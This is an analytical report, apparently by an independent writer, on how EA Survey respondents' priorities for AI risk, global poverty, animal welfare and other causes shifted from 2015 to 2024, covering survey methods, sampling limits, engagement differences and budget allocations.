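# What the EA Survey Shows About Effective Altruists' Shift Toward AI Risk, 2015 to 2024

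## What the EA Survey asks and who answers it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then do it. They divide this work into causes, which include global poverty, animal welfare, and reducing catastrophic risks, among them the risk that artificial intelligence does enormous harm (AI risk). Other causes concern the movement itself, such as recruiting new members or comparing causes with one another. The EA Survey is a recurring questionnaire for members of the movement. Volunteers began it in 2014, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it. In every wave since 2015, respondents have rated how highly the movement should prioritise each cause on a list.

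The causes compete for the same donors and careers, and effective altruists have long disagreed about how much should go to AI risk and how much to the world's poorest people. Supporters of poverty work point to suffering that is real and present. Many supporters of work on AI risk are longtermists, who hold that effects on the very distant future matter most, while others support it because they expect dangerous AI within ten years. The report on causes in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* opens with a warning from the philosopher Peter Singer that a movement with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) as its public face would struggle to stay broad. A commenter on Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (2024) cited an estimate that one funder, Open Philanthropy, supplied 72% of the money for building the movement, and that most of this went to longtermist work.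 The commenter argued that it would be unsurprising if members' opinions followed the funding. One of the researchers replied that the backing of prominent people probably influenced opinion as well, partly independently of funding.

### Who runs it

Two groups, .impact and Charity Science, released the first questionnaire in May 2014. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, analysed the replies of 813 people who described themselves as effective altruists. Respondents said yes or no to each of ten causes, with no limit on the number of yeses, so someone who wanted a little money to go to AI risk gave the same answer as someone who wanted nearly all of it to go there. The series of comparable ratings therefore starts in 2015.

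Volunteers at .impact, later renamed Rethink Charity, ran the 2015 wave. The 2017 wave was still volunteer-led, according to McCormick (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series: Cause Area Preferences*. In 2018 and 2019, Rethink Charity owned the project and researchers at Rethink Priorities analyzed the data. Since 2020, Rethink Priorities has presented the survey as its own. There was no wave in 2016. The 2020 wave ran so close to the end of the year that the team skipped 2021. From December 2023 to January 2024, the team ran a supplement with different questions instead of a 2023 wave.

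| Wave | Run by | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | .impact and Charity Science | 813 | self-described effective altruists |
| 2015 | .impact | 2,904 | everyone who took the survey |
| 2017 | Rethink Charity | 1,837 | everyone who took the survey |
| 2018 | Rethink Charity, with Rethink Priorities | 3,537 | everyone who took the survey |
| 2019 | Rethink Charity, with Rethink Priorities | 2,513 | valid responses from effective altruists |
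| 2020 | Rethink Priorities | 2,166 | valid responses from effective altruists |
| 2022 | Rethink Priorities | 3,567 | completed surveys |
| 2023 supplement | Rethink Priorities | about 600 | respondents |
| 2024 | Rethink Priorities | 2,078 | respondents |

The totals for 2015 to 2018 come from Whetstone and Hurford's *EA Survey 2018 Series*, the 2020 figure from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, and the 2022 figure from Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022: Demographics* (2023). They are not quite comparable. In 2018, for instance, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* kept 2,607 of the 3,537 responses after cleaning the data and excluding people who did not call themselves effective altruists. The 2017 wave is somewhat suspect, both because it was small and because Sleegers and Moss call it a strange outlier, with odd data on several questions.

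Between 2022 and 2024 the number of respondents fell by about 42%, from 3,567 to 2,078. The drop distorts averages only if some kinds of people stopped responding at a higher rate than others. The median age rose from 29 to 31, but the same people growing two years older would produce that increase. The fall in the share of undergraduates, from 17.7% in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024, is stronger evidence that the mix of respondents changed.

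### The cause question

Respondents give "a rough indication" of how much effective altruists should prioritise each cause. The wording of the options differed slightly in 2015 and 2017, without a change in meaning according to Elsey and Moss. The scale runs as follows:

1. No resources at all should go to this cause.
2. It is not a priority, but "should receive some resources".
3. It "deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities".
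4. It should be "a near-top priority".
5. It should be "the top priority".

This question is about what the movement should do, so a respondent who donates only to malaria charities can still rate AI risk 5. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. In 2018 and 2019 the form asked people to choose a single top priority but did not enforce this, and in 2018 about 16% of respondents chose several. The average for AI risk can therefore rise without the average for global poverty falling, and the two need separate explanations. Rethink Priorities acknowledged in 2019 that averages can also be misleading because respondents may not see the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

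Some waves added questions that made respondents weigh causes against each other. In 2019, respondents had to pick one of five broad areas: global poverty, animal welfare, meta (work on the movement itself), the long-term future, or other. The 2023 supplement asked what share of resources each cause should get. The 2024 wave also asked for percentages, but across four broad headings: longtermist, near-term and human-focused, near-term and animal-focused, and other. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024: Cause Prioritization*, warn against treating those headings as replacements for the 2022 groupings.

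The list of causes has changed more than the scale. AI risk, global poverty, animal welfare, climate change and cause prioritisation (research into which causes matter most) have been on it throughout. In 2015 and 2017 the list also included politics and a catch-all for far-future concerns other than AI. The 2018 wave added biosecurity, nuclear security, other existential risks and mental health. The 2020 wave dropped improving rationality and decision-making, and added "broad longtermism" and a separate item for movement building, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. Global poverty became "global health and poverty" in later waves.

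AI risk and global poverty are the safest pair to follow over time because they were always on the list. Which cause counts as the most popular is less certain, because it depends on how the list divides causes. A reader of McCormick's 2017 post pointed out that the list grouped health, education and economic programmes under poverty but split concern for the future into AI and everything else. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* calls this problem "splitting the vote", and that year's finer categories made it worse. Another reader of the 2017 post complained that the list mixed goals, such as animal welfare, with ways of pursuing them, such as politics.

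To get around the splitting, the researchers combine causes whose ratings tend to go together. In the 2022 analysis, the longtermist group includes AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear risk, other existential risks and other longtermist work. The neartermist group includes global poverty, mental health and other near-term work. Animal welfare, climate change, cause prioritisation and movement building are in neither group. The labels reflect how the ratings group together, and they are not a good guide to people's motives. A commenter objected that someone can want to reduce nuclear risk for the sake of people alive today, and Elsey and Moss make much the same point in their notes.

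### The engagement scale

Since 2019 respondents have also placed themselves on a five-level scale of involvement in EA. Rethink Priorities attached a description to each level, in substance:

1. **No engagement:** has heard of effective altruism but does not follow its content or ideas.
2. **Mild:** has taken in a few articles, podcasts or events, for example about five hours on the website of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.
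3. **Moderate:** has taken in more, perhaps as a podcast subscriber or a regular at a local group, and sometimes considers EA principles when deciding about a career or donations.
4. **Considerable:** has engaged extensively, for example by attending an EA Global conference, applying for career coaching or organising a meetup, and often considers those principles.
5. **High:** is heavily involved, perhaps helping to lead a group or working at an EA-aligned organisation, and makes heavy use of the principles.

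Later analyses classify respondents at levels 4 and 5 as highly engaged and those at levels 1 to 3 as less engaged.

The examples emphasise taking part in the community. A commenter on Elsey and Moss argued that the scale ranks direct work at EA organisations above earning money to donate or pursuing a career elsewhere, so people who care about global health would be placed in the lower group even when they are just as committed. One of the researchers agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment or impact, but added that other markers of involvement, such as a Giving What We Can pledge, show the same tilt towards longtermist causes.

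### Who answers

The survey uses a convenience sample, meaning the people whom the organisers could reach and who chose to reply. Hurford and colleagues explained in 2014 that pollsters can write to a random selection of Americans because they know where Americans live, but nobody knows who is an effective altruist without asking. Searching the general public for them is impractical because there are so few. When Rethink Priorities surveyed a representative sample of about 6,000 people in the United States, it found around 150 who plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and perhaps one to three with any real involvement.

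The organisers recruit respondents where effective altruists gather. McGeoch and Hurford report that in 2017 the organisers approached more than 300 people and groups, and included in the analysis anyone who identified, "however loosely", as an effective altruist. In 2018 the largest sources of respondents were the EA newsletter (1,228 people), the EA Forum (441) and links from friends (426), according to Whetstone and Hurford.

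The share of respondents recruited through each channel changes between survey waves. LessWrong, a discussion site that has long covered AI, supplied 288 of the 813 respondents in 2014, but its main link brought in only 22 people in 2018. LessWrong members rate AI risk higher than other respondents do, so this shift would, if anything, have lowered the average rating of AI risk.

McGeoch and Hurford use a contrived example to show how badly uneven recruitment can mislead. Suppose one blog has 500 effective altruists among its readers, all men, and 400 of them reply, while a Facebook group has 1,000, all women, and 100 reply. The true population is one-third male, but the sample is 80% male. Cause ratings could be skewed in the same way if supporters of AI risk and supporters of poverty replied at different rates.

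The early survey teams tried to check how representative their respondents were. In 2014 they messaged 200 random members of the main EA Facebook group and offered a chance to win $250, but only 28 replied. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the group's other respondents, but a sample that small could reveal only very large differences.

In 2015 the team first sent the survey only to that Facebook group, with strict instructions not to share it. This gave them respondents of known origin to compare with everyone who came later. They found that respondents from different channels differed in diet and gender, but could not detect a difference in main cause. By 2017, however, McGeoch and Hurford found that people from different channels did differ in the causes they favoured.

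None of these checks can replace a census. National pollsters weight their samples to match known population figures, but no such figures exist for effective altruism. Rethink Priorities estimates that the 2019 survey reached about 40% of highly engaged effective altruists and a much smaller share of the less engaged. In 2024 the team still suspected that less engaged people were less likely to take part. The highly engaged made up 44% of respondents in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022, which could mean that the movement became more committed or that the survey reached a narrower part of it. Recruitment alone can change this share. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* asked the same engagement question of people chosen partly for their involvement and found them far more engaged than EA Survey respondents.

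### Repeated ratings, group comparisons and matched respondents

The simplest evidence of change comes from comparing a cause's average rating in one wave with its average in the next. This shows whether opinion among respondents has moved, but not why. The average for AI risk can rise because people changed their minds, or because people who cared less about AI left and people who cared more took their place. Rethink Priorities warned in 2020 that its trend lines might include this second kind of change, called a composition effect.

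Comparisons between groups in the same wave hold the date fixed. They can show whether highly engaged respondents rate AI risk higher than less engaged respondents do, or whether a cohort (everyone who got involved in the same year) differs from later cohorts. They can't show whether involvement changes people's priorities or people with certain priorities are more likely to get involved.

Comparing cohorts can also mislead, as Sleegers and Moss illustrate with gender. If 50 men and 50 women join every year, and each year 10 women and 5 men leave, the older cohorts will look more male even though recruitment never changed. Following one cohort through several waves can reveal these uneven departures, because gender is a stable trait. This works less well for causes, since a cohort's support for work on poverty can shrink because supporters leave or because people change their minds, and the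 averages look the same either way.

Comparing the same people's answers across waves helps separate changes in individuals' answers from changes in who takes the survey. Since 2017 the organisers have been able to link some people's answers by email address, and in 2024 people who had consented could start from their own 2022 answers, as *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) explains. If the same person rates poverty 5 in one wave and 3 in the next, that person's answer has changed, whoever else took the survey. But the people who can be matched may not be representative. Just over 90% of respondents in 2022 and in 2024 gave the researchers some means of tracking them, yet about three-quarters of the trackable people from 2022 do not appear in the 2024 data, and they may have left because of their priorities.

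The 2019 survey used a simpler method than matching responses across years. It asked people whether they had most prioritised a different cause when they first got involved. The question got 1,944 answers, but it relies on memory and also misses everyone who had already left effective altruism.

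## Ratings of AI risk and global poverty from 2015 to 2024

When the ratings began in 2015, global poverty was far ahead of AI risk. By 2024 the two were level, though slightly more respondents put AI risk at the top. AI risk caught up mainly by gaining support. Global poverty gets fewer "top priority" answers than in the early waves, but respondents are about as likely as in 2018 to place it at or near the top.

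| Wave | Poverty: top priority | AI risk: top priority | Poverty: top or near-top | AI risk: top or near-top | Leading cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 37% | at most 9.4% | – | – | poverty |
| 2017 | about 41% | about 16% | – | about 45% | poverty |
| 2018 | about 27% | about 16% | 65% | 31–48% | poverty |
| 2019 | about 22% of answers | just below climate change | 62% | 44–49% | poverty |
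| 2020 | – | – | – | – | poverty |
| 2022 | – | – | – | – | poverty, AI risk and biosecurity about level |
| 2024 | 30% | 35% | about 70% | about 70% | AI risk and poverty about level |

Most of the percentages are shares of respondents, but the 2019 poverty figure in the second column is a share of all "top priority" answers, and some respondents gave more than one.

### Poverty's early lead

In 2015, .impact found that 37% of the 2,352 respondents who considered themselves effective altruists named poverty as the top priority. Cause prioritisation came second with 9.4%, so at most that share chose AI risk.

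In the 2017 survey, 601 people (about 41%) put global poverty at the top, and 237 (about 16%) put AI risk there. The share of respondents who wanted no resources to go to AI risk had changed more, falling from about 16% in the earlier surveys to about 6%. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 62.7% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. The Bay Area supplied only 3.7% of respondents, so the overall figure was about 45%.

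There is no equivalent figure for poverty in 2017. Poverty had about 41% of the top ratings and about 14% of the near-top ratings, but these can't be added because the 14% must be a share of all near-top answers, not of respondents. Poverty had the largest near-top share of any cause, so if these were shares of respondents, AI risk's combined top and near-top share could have been at most 30% (its own 16% plus 14%), well short of 45%.

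Rethink Priorities reported that 65% of respondents to the 2018 survey rated poverty a top or near-top priority, compared with between 31% and 48% for most other causes, including AI risk. The median rating was 4 for poverty and 3 for every other cause. Still, for nearly every cause, at least half of respondents thought it deserved significant resources.

In 2019 climate change received slightly more "top priority" answers than AI risk, reversing the previous year's order. Rethink Priorities did not consider the difference substantial, and could not tell whether opinions had changed or the survey had reached different people. On the full five-point scale, AI risk still ranked third, behind poverty and cause prioritisation and ahead of climate change. Counting only the top answers favours causes with a small, committed following, which climate change had.

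### Vote-splitting and the single-choice question

Global poverty led in these years partly because of vote-splitting. From 2018, four people who all cared most about preventing catastrophe could each choose a different item (AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security or other existential risks), so none of the four items would look popular. Letting respondents give several causes a rating of 5 reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

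Adding the catastrophic risks together did not put them ahead of global poverty in 2017. In the corrected count, 237 people chose AI risk as their top priority and 150 chose other far-future concerns, for a total of 387, compared with 601 for poverty. One reader had earlier calculated that about 800 people put the long-term future first, against 600 for poverty, from a chart that mistakenly showed near-top answers under the heading of top priorities.

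In 2018, whether catastrophic risks rated about as high as poverty depended on how the answers were combined. A commenter who regrouped them got 28% for catastrophic risks, 27% for poverty and 27% for work on the movement itself and related research. Rethink Priorities combined the same four risks and found them significantly behind poverty. The results probably differ because of double counting. Adding the percentages counts someone who gave a 5 to both AI risk and biosecurity twice, whereas Rethink Priorities counted each person once.

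In 2019 the team therefore asked the question directly, and made respondents choose one broad area. The long-term future (including catastrophic and existential risks) won with 40.8% of 2,024 answers, and poverty had about 32%. Because the same people had also rated the individual causes, Rethink Priorities could trace where each cause's supporters went:

| Cause rated "top priority" | Most common choice of broad area | Share |
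|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | global poverty | 87% |
| AI risk | long-term future | 85% |
| Animal welfare | animal welfare | 80% |
| Other existential risks | long-term future | 77% |
| Nuclear security | long-term future | 60% |
| Biosecurity | long-term future | 55% |
| Climate change | long-term future | 46% |
| Mental health | global poverty | 37% |
| Cause prioritisation | work on the movement (long-term future had 35%) | 36% |

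People who favoured AI risk and people who favoured poverty were about equally likely to choose the matching broad cause. The long-term future got more support overall because many supporters of the other risks and of climate change also chose it.

The climate supporters make the result harder to interpret. One researcher doubted that most of them were longtermists in the sense effective altruists use the word. They tended to be newer to the movement and less involved in it, and in most respects they resembled supporters of poverty work more than supporters of AI work. Someone worried about the climate might choose "long-term future" because it is the only option that sounds right, without accepting longtermism. The long-term future led poverty by only about 170 people, so climate supporters could account for a good part of the gap. The same researcher later said that he did not much like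 the question, because the answers did not match the individual ratings well.

Answers to the single-choice question show that vote-splitting occurred. In 2019, poverty was the most popular single cause, but a broad category that included AI risk was more popular than poverty. Neither result shows that AI risk alone had overtaken poverty, and when respondents rated causes individually, they rated AI risk well below poverty.

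### How the lead disappeared

Poverty kept its lead in 2020, with an average rating significantly higher than that of any other cause. Cause prioritisation and AI risk came next, with nearly equal averages. Rethink Priorities compared the averages using a linear mixed model, a statistical method that accounts for the same person rating every cause and for some people rating everything highly.

By the next wave, in late 2022, the lead had gone. About 3,000 people rated the causes, and poverty, AI risk and biosecurity came out roughly equal. The researchers checked this with a measure called the probability of superiority. It estimates how often people would prefer one cause to another if they had to choose between the two. For causes A and B, each respondent scores 1 if they rated A higher, 0.5 if they rated the two the same and 0 if they rated B higher. The measure is the average of these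 scores:

probability of superiority = (number rating A higher + half the number rating them equally) ÷ number rating both

If 40 out of 100 people rate AI risk above poverty, 30 rate poverty higher and 30 rate them equally, the result is (40 + 15) ÷ 100, or 0.55, counting each tie as half. This is a slight advantage for AI risk. A value of 0.5 means that neither cause has an advantage, and 0.67 corresponds to a two-to-one preference. In 2022 the comparisons among poverty, AI risk and biosecurity were all close to 0.5. Biosecurity had about a two-to-one advantage over climate change, and poverty about a three-to-one advantage over mental health.

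This measure suits the survey better than a difference between averages does because it uses only the order of a person's ratings, so uneven steps on the scale don't matter. But it ignores how strongly people prefer one cause to another. A value of 0.5 could mean that everyone rated AI risk and poverty equally, or that half the respondents gave AI risk a 5 and poverty a 1 while the other half did the reverse.

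Another analysis of the 2022 data suggests that many respondents did prefer one kind of cause but disagreed about which, even though the overall ratings were tied. The researchers looked at which causes each person rated highest, whether that rating was a 5 or lower. About 38% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, 21% only to neartermist causes, and 26% to at least one of each. The remaining 16% or so gave it to neither kind.

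That camp is probably somewhat smaller than it appears. The longtermist group contained five items and the neartermist group three, so a respondent with no real preference between the groups had more chances to give a longtermist item the highest rating. Listing many similar causes splits support among them, which hurts each one individually, but it helps the group when their results are combined.

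### AI risk and animal welfare in 2024

In the 2024 wave, 35% of respondents rated AI risk the top priority and 30% rated global poverty the top priority. About 70% rated each cause top or near-top, and both average ratings were just below 4. The percentages include only people who rated the cause in question, between 1,795 and 1,877 per cause, so the 2024 figures for AI risk and poverty can be compared directly. AI risk's five-point lead in top ratings is small, and the researchers describe the two causes as tied.

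Biosecurity came next, with broad but mild support. 15% of respondents called it the top priority and 47% called it near-top. Ballan gives the combined figure as 62% in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Rethink Priorities' February 2026 summary of the 2024 results.

Animal welfare had more top ratings than biosecurity (21%), but a lower average, because about 45% of respondents gave it a 3 or less. Its rise is still one of the clearest changes in the series. In 2017 it was one of the causes that many respondents wanted to give nothing to. In 2020 it was still behind climate change and movement building, and in 2024 it joined the highest-rated causes for the first time. Only AI risk and animal welfare had higher average ratings in 2024 than in 2022. Describing the period only as a move from poverty to AI therefore leaves out the rise of animal welfare,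 which the researchers do not class as longtermist.

Since 2022 the survey has asked respondents how far they agree with a statement of longtermism. Between 2022 and 2024, average agreement fell very slightly, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while the rating of AI risk rose. Respondents who agree with the statement still tend to rate AI risk higher.

These ratings are now about two years old. The survey opened on 9 December 2024 and was due to close at the end of that month, according to *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*. Rethink Priorities planned to run a smaller interim survey in 2025 and the next full wave in 2026. A reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no 2025 survey.

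### Whether support for poverty fell

The second column of the table shows about 41% of respondents putting poverty at the top in 2017 and a figure of about 22% for 2019, but the two are not directly comparable because their bases differ. In 2019, 1,687 people named at least one top priority and 278 of them named more than one, so there were at least 1,965 "top priority" answers. If 22% of these were for poverty, then at least 430 or so people put it at the top, which is about 26% of those who named a top priority, or 21% of the 2,033 who rated any cause.

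Adding causes to the list also lowers poverty's share of all the answers, even if nobody rates poverty lower. Suppose 100 people give poverty a 5 and another 100 give a 5 to something else, so poverty has half the answers. If the survey adds biosecurity and 50 of the same people also give it a 5, poverty's share drops to 40%, though 100 people still give poverty a 5.

With the base corrected, the share of respondents giving global poverty the top rating still fell between 2017 and 2019, but it then recovered. Among those who rated the cause, 30% gave it the top rating in 2024, and the closest comparable figure for 2019 is about 21%. Part of that recovery may be due to a change in the survey's wording. In 2018 and 2019 the top option included the instruction "Please choose one", which would have led some people with two favourite causes to give one of them a 4. The wording published for 2020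 and 2022 does not include this instruction.

The share of "top or near-top" ratings avoids much of this problem, because someone who moves poverty from 5 to 4 still counts. For poverty, the share was 65% in 2018, 62% in 2019 and about 70% in 2024, which shows no sign of a fall over the period. These percentages are based on similar but not identical groups. The 2019 analysis left out people who answered "not considered" or "not sure", and the 2024 figure covers people who rated that cause. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence of change, especially since the label had become "global health and poverty" by 2024 and may have appealed to more people.

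For AI risk, the same measure hardly changed between 2017, when it was about 45%, and 2019, when it was between 44% and 49%. By 2024 it had risen to about 70%. This increase of at least 20 points did not come with a matching fall in the measure for global poverty.

The researchers report that poverty's average rating has fallen since 2015, although the share of respondents giving it a 4 or 5 has held steady. This can happen when people lower their rating from 5 to 4, which reduces the average and the number of top ratings but not the combined share. Many effective altruists seem to no longer consider poverty the leading cause but still think it deserves a great deal of money.

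### The supposed peak in 2020

The report on the 2024 wave divides the decade into phases. Poverty was the clear leader in 2015. Ratings of most causes then rose, and most peaked in 2020. From 2022 to 2024 the ratings spread apart, as AI risk and animal welfare kept rising while the others fell. The researchers suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and plentiful funding contributed to the peak, and that money became scarcer from 2021 because of "FTX and related events". FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism.

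The earlier reports don't fit this account well. In its report on the 2020 wave, Rethink Priorities found that poverty's average rating had fallen steadily since 2015 and that cause prioritisation had stayed fairly constant. Ratings of the existential risks added in 2018 had risen only slightly, which is hard to describe as general growth. In the report on the 2022 wave, the researchers found "quite large" increases for nuclear security and biosecurity between 2020 and 2022, and increases for several other causes. If so, neither nuclear security nor biosecurity peaked in 2020.

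The researchers' later claim that the rating of nuclear security fell between 2020 and 2024 could still be true if the rating rose until 2022 and then dropped below its 2020 level. But it would then have peaked in 2022.

The dates of the outside events also suggest a later peak. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, more than a year after the 2020 wave, so it can't have raised ratings in that wave. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month the 2022 wave opened, so it can't explain a shortage of money in 2021. Only the pandemic came early enough. The share of respondents who made biosecurity the top priority rose from 4% in 2019 to 6% in 2020, which may be a small effect of the pandemic.

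Even a peak in 2022 would be weak evidence that these events caused it. The 2022 report notes that AI risk and other causes had risen at the same time as biosecurity and nuclear security, and that the movement may have been promoting existential risks more. Without comparable ratings from 2021 or 2023, the survey can't show whether a change came before or after a particular event. The average rating for AI risk rose from 2019 to 2022 and again from 2022 to 2024, after FTX had collapsed and while ratings for most other causes were falling, so it doesn't fit a pattern of peak and decline, whichever peak year is correct.

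## How preferences differ with engagement

AI risk and global poverty are nearly tied in the latest averages, but respondents who are heavily involved in effective altruism tend to favour AI risk, while less involved respondents tend to favour global poverty. Rethink Priorities has found some version of this pattern in every wave since 2018, using several measures of involvement.

### Members of the EA Forum and LessWrong

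Before the engagement scale existed, the researchers used membership of online communities as a proxy for engagement. In 2018, 523 respondents, about a fifth of the sample, belonged to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Rethink Priorities found that Forum members chose global poverty as the top priority less often than other respondents did, and AI risk and cause prioritisation more often. Climate change was the third most popular top priority in the whole sample but among the least popular with Forum members. Average support for poverty was highest among people who belonged to neither the Forum nor LessWrong and lowest among people who belonged to both, and the reverse was true for AI risk.

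In 2019, Rethink Priorities estimated these differences while holding respondents' other characteristics constant. The odds of giving AI risk the top rating were 2.5 times as high for LessWrong members as for non-members (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). Because this ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, if 20% of non-members gave the top rating, the figure for members would be about 38%, not 50%. When respondents had to choose a single broad cause area, LessWrong members were 19.8 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future.

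These differences between groups are big, but they don't predict any one person's preferences well. None of the 2018 models accounted for more than 17% of the variation in preferences, and the 2019 models accounted for between 2% and 15%. Rethink Priorities also thought the 2019 estimates were probably too high, partly because the characteristics overlap. For instance, 60% of LessWrong members were also Forum members, so it is hard to tell which membership matters.

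Preferences also varied with the organisations people had engaged with. In 2019, those who got involved through Giving What We Can were 10 points more likely to choose poverty, and those who got involved through The Life You Can Save were 16 points more likely. Both organisations historically focused on poverty. People who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely to choose the long-term future.

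### Preferences by self-reported engagement

The five-level engagement scale gave the researchers a more direct measure. In 2020, Rethink Priorities found that support for longtermist causes rose with engagement and support for neartermist causes fell. For the 2022 wave, Elsey and Moss looked at which kind of cause received each person's highest rating:

| Highest rating went to | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
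|---|---|---|
| only longtermist causes | 47% | 26% |
| only neartermist causes | 13% | 31% |
| both kinds, or neither | about 40% | about 43% |

The highly engaged favoured longtermist causes over neartermist ones by more than three to one, while the less engaged leaned only slightly towards neartermist causes. The last row, which is the remainder after subtracting the other two, shows that a large part of each group favoured neither.

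The individual ratings in 2022 showed the same pattern. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk and biosecurity above global poverty, and rated climate change especially low. Less engaged respondents rated climate change above most other causes, though below global poverty.

By 2024 the disagreement was more specifically about AI. Highly engaged respondents still rated AI risk, animal welfare and movement building higher than less engaged respondents did, and rated global poverty and climate change lower. But the two groups rated biosecurity and nuclear security about the same, which suggests that the highly engaged were not simply more concerned about catastrophes in general.

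### Gender and age

Differences in preferences between engagement levels could partly reflect differences in age or gender. In 2019, Rethink Priorities found that more engaged respondents were younger on average. Men and women reported similar levels of engagement, but men were more likely to belong to the EA Forum and LessWrong.

The researchers used multiple regression, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with a given rating when the others are held constant. The 2022 models included engagement, age, gender, ethnicity, student status, residence in the United States and year of joining. Engagement was generally the strongest predictor of people's priorities that year, and it was the strongest again in 2024.

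Preferences also differ by gender, though to a smaller extent. In 2018, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women made AI risk the top priority, while 7.9% of men and 15.7% of women chose climate change. Poverty was the most common choice for both. In 2020, respondents who were not men rated neartermist causes higher than men did at every level of engagement, but among the more engaged, they rated longtermist causes about as highly as men did. In the 2022 regressions, men still leaned more towards longtermist causes. In 2024, the clearest gender difference was that women and non-binary respondents rated climate change and mental health higher than men did.

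Older respondents leaned more towards neartermist causes in 2022. Living in the United States also seemed to affect preferences that year, but the researchers dropped this variable in 2024 after finding that unusual results from a few other countries, such as India and the Philippines, probably explained the apparent effect.

### How respondents would divide the budget

Someone can rate AI risk and poverty equally highly, but can't give 60% of a budget to each. The 2023 supplement asked respondents to divide the movement's resources among six headings, with these average results:

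| Heading | Average share |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risk | 23.2% |
| Farmed animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Other existential risks | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

The researchers estimated that roughly half of respondents gave their largest share to global health and 37% to AI risk, counting ties. Highly engaged respondents, the group that leaned most towards longtermist causes, gave more to AI and farmed animals and less to global health. But the order of the causes stayed the same, with global health still getting the largest share.

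Global health's lead depends on counting AI separately from the other existential risks. AI and the other existential risks together received 39.2%, well ahead of global health. The two animal categories together received 23.8%, about the same as AI risk. The supplement was also small, and the number of respondents varied a lot from question to question.

The 2024 wave used broader headings and had a larger sample:

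| Heading | All respondents | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist, including global catastrophic risks | about 35% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term, human-focused | about 37% | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Near-term, animal-focused | about 24% | slightly more | slightly less |
| Other | about 10% | – | – |

Engagement was the only characteristic substantially related to respondents' allocations. Highly engaged respondents gave about 9 percentage points more to longtermist causes than to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents gave about 16 points less to longtermist causes than to near-term human causes. The averages for all respondents add up to more than 100% because each covers only the people who gave a figure for that category.

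These gaps are smaller than the three-to-one preference of the highly engaged in 2022. The 2022 measure records only which kind of cause a person rates highest, so someone who slightly prefers AI risk to poverty counts as fully longtermist, even though they might give the two causes 40% and 35% of a budget. Most highly engaged respondents may well put AI first and still want a lot of money to go to the world's poorest people.

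Global health receives a larger share of actual spending than respondents wanted, and animal welfare a smaller share. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) estimates that effective giving organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025. Roughly 50% went to global health, 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks (up from 20% in 2024) and 10% to animal welfare. These categories don't exactly match the survey's, and much of the global health money came through the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose donors aren't necessarily effective altruists. By contrast, the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) allocated about 50% to catastrophic risks and 35% to global health.

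Funding for both AI safety and GiveWell's recommendations has grown since. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In November 2026 it announced a further $3.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, which brought its total for 2026–2028 to $4.5 billion (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

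### What the whole movement might prefer

Highly engaged and less engaged effective altruists disagree, so any overall figure depends on how many of each the survey reaches. The highly engaged were about 55% of respondents in 2022. They are probably a smaller share of the movement, but that share is unknown.

The following calculation is not from Rethink Priorities, though it uses their figures. Let *h* be the true share of highly engaged people, and suppose that people who did not reply have the same preferences as respondents in their engagement group. On the 2022 measure, the shares of the movement favouring only one kind of cause would be:

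longtermist = 47*h* + 26(1 − *h*) = 26 + 21*h*

neartermist = 31 − 18*h*

These are equal when 39*h* = 5, so longtermist causes lead unless *h* is below about 13%.

For the 2024 budget question, the average allocations would be:

longtermist = 38.9*h* + 29.7(1 − *h*) = 29.7 + 9.2*h*

near-term human = 45.8 − 16.2*h*

These are equal when 25.4*h* = 16.1, so near-term human causes lead unless *h* is above about 63%.

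| True share highly engaged | 2022: only longtermist | 2022: only neartermist | 2024 budget: longtermist | 2024 budget: near-term human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 29% | 31% | 44% |
| 25% | 31% | 27% | 32% | 42% |
| 55% | 38% | 21% | 35% | 37% |
| 75% | 42% | 18% | 37% | 34% |

The two measures point in opposite directions if *h* is anywhere between 13% and 63%, and the true share may well be in that range. If the 2022 survey reached 40% of the highly engaged, as Rethink Priorities estimated for 2019, and 10% of the less engaged, then every 100 respondents would represent about 138 highly engaged people and 450 less engaged ones, making *h* about 23%. *h* would be below 13% only if the survey had reached fewer than about 5% of the less engaged.

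So it would be a mistake to quote either result as the view of effective altruists in general. More of them may rank longtermist causes first, even though on average they would give a larger budget to near-term human causes.

### Whether the scale counts poverty supporters fairly

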